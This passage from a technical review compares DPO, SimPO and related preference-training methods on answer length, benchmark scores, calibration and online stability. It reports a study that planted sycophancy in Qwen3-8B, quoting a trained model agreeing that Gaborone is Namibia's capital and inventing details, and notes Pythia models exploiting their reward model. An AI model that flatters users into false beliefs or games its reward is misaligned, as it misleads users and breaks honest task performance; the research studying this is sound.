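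The paper prints one answer from each model to a request for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. The DPO model gives the ingredients, ten steps and a sentence on serving. The model trained with the plain loss adds two lists of toppings, a note on other kinds of flour and a closing offer of further help. One recipe can't establish a habit, but the closing offer is the sort of stock phrase that one might have hoped training without a reference model would remove.

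SimPO's length normalisation appears to prevent most of this growth. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO without it produces longer, lower-quality text. Answers from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 1,899 characters (the unit is apparently characters) before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. In Pan and colleagues' Pre-DPO experiments, SimPO also gave shorter answers than DPO for three of four starting models.

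The claim that SimPO barely lengthens answers has exceptions, though. Answers from Meng and colleagues' strongest model, built on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, grew 17% in length, from 1,571 to 1,833. Without a DPO run on the same model and data, we cannot tell whether a reference term would have reduced this growth.

### SimPO's lead over DPO

Meng and colleagues report better results for SimPO than for DPO on several models. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models:

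| Training | Fine-tuned from pretrained | Instruction-tuned release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

SimPO's lead depends on the benchmark. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and DPO had equal scores for both models. On Arena-Hard, CPO did slightly better than SimPO with the instruction-tuned model (22.6% to 21.0%). CPO's answers were probably long, however, since its AlpacaEval win rate for that model fell from 28.8% to 23.8% after the length correction.

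Any such comparison depends on how carefully the researchers tuned each method. ORPO, for example, scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2, more than Zephyr-β, which was trained using DPO with β = 0.1. When Liu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01, DPO scored 16.25%, more than ORPO. On MT-Bench, Liao and colleagues found that most of the β values they tried for DPO made a Mistral model substantially worse than β = 0.01 did, and some made it worse than before training.

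Poor tuning of β does not seem to explain SimPO's lead on the first Mistral model. Liu and colleagues' tuned DPO run started from a very similar model, also Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset. It scored 16.25%, only about a point above the DPO score in Meng and colleagues' table and about five points below SimPO's 21.5%. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained and evaluated their models separately. SimPO also has two parameters to tune, while DPO has one.

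Even if the lead is real, removing the reference model may not be the cause, because SimPO also adds length normalisation and a target margin to DPO. When Liu and colleagues removed only the reference term, the win rate fell. So either the other two changes provide much of the benefit, or removing the reference helps only in combination with them. Comparing SimPO with length-normalised DPO on the same data, with equal tuning effort, would isolate the reference model's effect better than the usual comparison with standard DPO.

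The saving in computation is less disputed. According to Liao and colleagues, SimPO cuts training time by about 20% relative to DPO.

### A model trained to be sycophantic

*DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, a 2026 post on a personal research blog, describes an attempt to remove a planted habit with DPO and SimPO. The author fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, then trained the resulting model on 3,074 pairs in which an honest response was chosen over a sycophantic one. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers.

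| Measure | Qwen3-8B before any training | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate sycophancy | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.176 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 25.9% | 26.4% | 10.4% |
| Sycophantic feedback on mathematics | 6.8% | 5.4% | 9.5% |

DPO brought the planted sycophancy back to roughly its original level, and SimPO reduced it well below that. But SimPO also made the model's feedback on mathematics worse, perhaps because the model now disputed correct solutions, and factual accuracy was 0.558 after SimPO compared with 0.577 after DPO.

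The wording of the answers also differed. When an unsure user suggested that Gaborone might be the capital of Namibia, the DPO model began "You're absolutely right!" and invented details about the city. The SimPO model replied that Gaborone is the capital of Botswana. The author didn't find "You're absolutely right" in any of the SimPO answers examined, but gives no count for either model. The only printed answer from the sycophantic SFT model opens with "Oh, absolutely!", so the DPO model may not have inherited the exact phrase.

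The author hypothesises that the reference model kept DPO from changing the model more deeply. The evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's internal activity. A probe trained to detect sycophancy in the SFT model scored 0.677 on the DPO model and 0.503 on the SimPO model, where 0.5 is chance. But the same probe scored 0.611 on the original Qwen3-8B, which never had the planted habit, so much of the signal in the DPO model may not be inherited. New probes could still detect sycophancy in the SimPO model, as the author acknowledges, so the pattern had changed rather than disappeared.

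The behavioural difference has other possible explanations. The honest response won in every pair, and with unanimous labels the reference term can only slow the change, not limit it. Such slowing is plausible here because a sycophantic reference model should make many pairs pessimistic, the problem HyPO addresses. SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1 keeps a pair's gradient weight above 0.5 until the chosen response leads by 0.5 nats per token, or 150 nats for 300-token responses.

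The learning settings matter at least as much. The final SimPO run made three passes at a learning rate of five millionths, which the author chose after several trials. In an earlier trial at one millionth, the top of the range that the post attributes to Meng and colleagues, the model learned nothing. The loss rose, and the model gave the honest response the higher score in only 4% of pairs. The starting weights had preserved the habit even though there was no reference term.

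The author notes that this compares only two methods on one model, and that the methods differ in normalisation, loss shape and the scale of β as well as in the reference model. Dropping the reference model isn't enough to reduce sycophancy, since SimPO and ORPO still transferred sycophantic agreement from teacher models in Blank and colleagues' runs.

### Accuracy and calibration

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine a different possible drawback, the tendency to give wrong answers with high confidence. They trained the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one pass, then asked it 22,267 factual questions. They measured the model's confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence,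 so a lower value is better.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.357 | 1,615 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.1% | 0.378 | 1,641 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 46.8% | 0.389 | 1,701 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 45.4% | 0.390 | 1,687 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the reference model has a stabilising role and that SimPO does worst on every measure, but their figures support only part of this. DPO with β = 0.05 was almost as badly calibrated as SimPO and produced more confident errors. SimPO made the model's prediction of an answer's first token less certain than DPO did, by both measures in the paper.

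A rough calculation suggests that SimPO's calibration error rose mainly because accuracy fell. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, SimPO would have raised average confidence the least, from 83.5% before training to 84.4%, compared with 84.9% after DPO at β = 0.1 and 85.7% at β = 0.05.

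SimPO's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than that of DPO at β = 0.1, a difference well outside sampling error with this many questions. But the comparison includes only one SimPO run, at one setting of γ. The protocol's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, above the range that the Qwen3 post attributes to SimPO's developers, and a lower rate might have reduced accuracy less. The experiment shows that this SimPO configuration lowered accuracy, but it can't separate the effect of removing the reference model from the effects of the normalisation, the margin and the learning rate.

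### Fresh responses instead of fixed pairs

Training on a fixed dataset may hide some of the reference model's effects. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive SimPO from the same entropy objective as the plain loss. Length normalisation and the target margin are practical additions that don't follow from the derivation. They also test the entropy objective in online training, where the policy keeps generating new responses and a reward model scores them. The policy can easily increase its entropy bonus by writing longer text, so they divide the bonus by response length.

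The task was again to summarise Reddit posts with Pythia models. At a learning rate of one millionth, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all soon began to exploit the reward model, whatever the size of the entropy bonus. With a KL penalty instead, training at that rate was stable for the two larger models. With the entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to improve on its SFT version even at one twentieth of that rate.

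The smallest model did train successfully at one tenth of the learning rate, but it performed about as well without the entropy bonus that was supposed to replace the reference model, so the low rate had kept it stable. Each configuration had only one run, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model was less stable than the smaller and larger ones, so chance may account for some of the pattern. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that SimPO works offline because a fixed dataset limits which responses can influence training and because the target margin supplies some of the regularisation that a reference model would provide.
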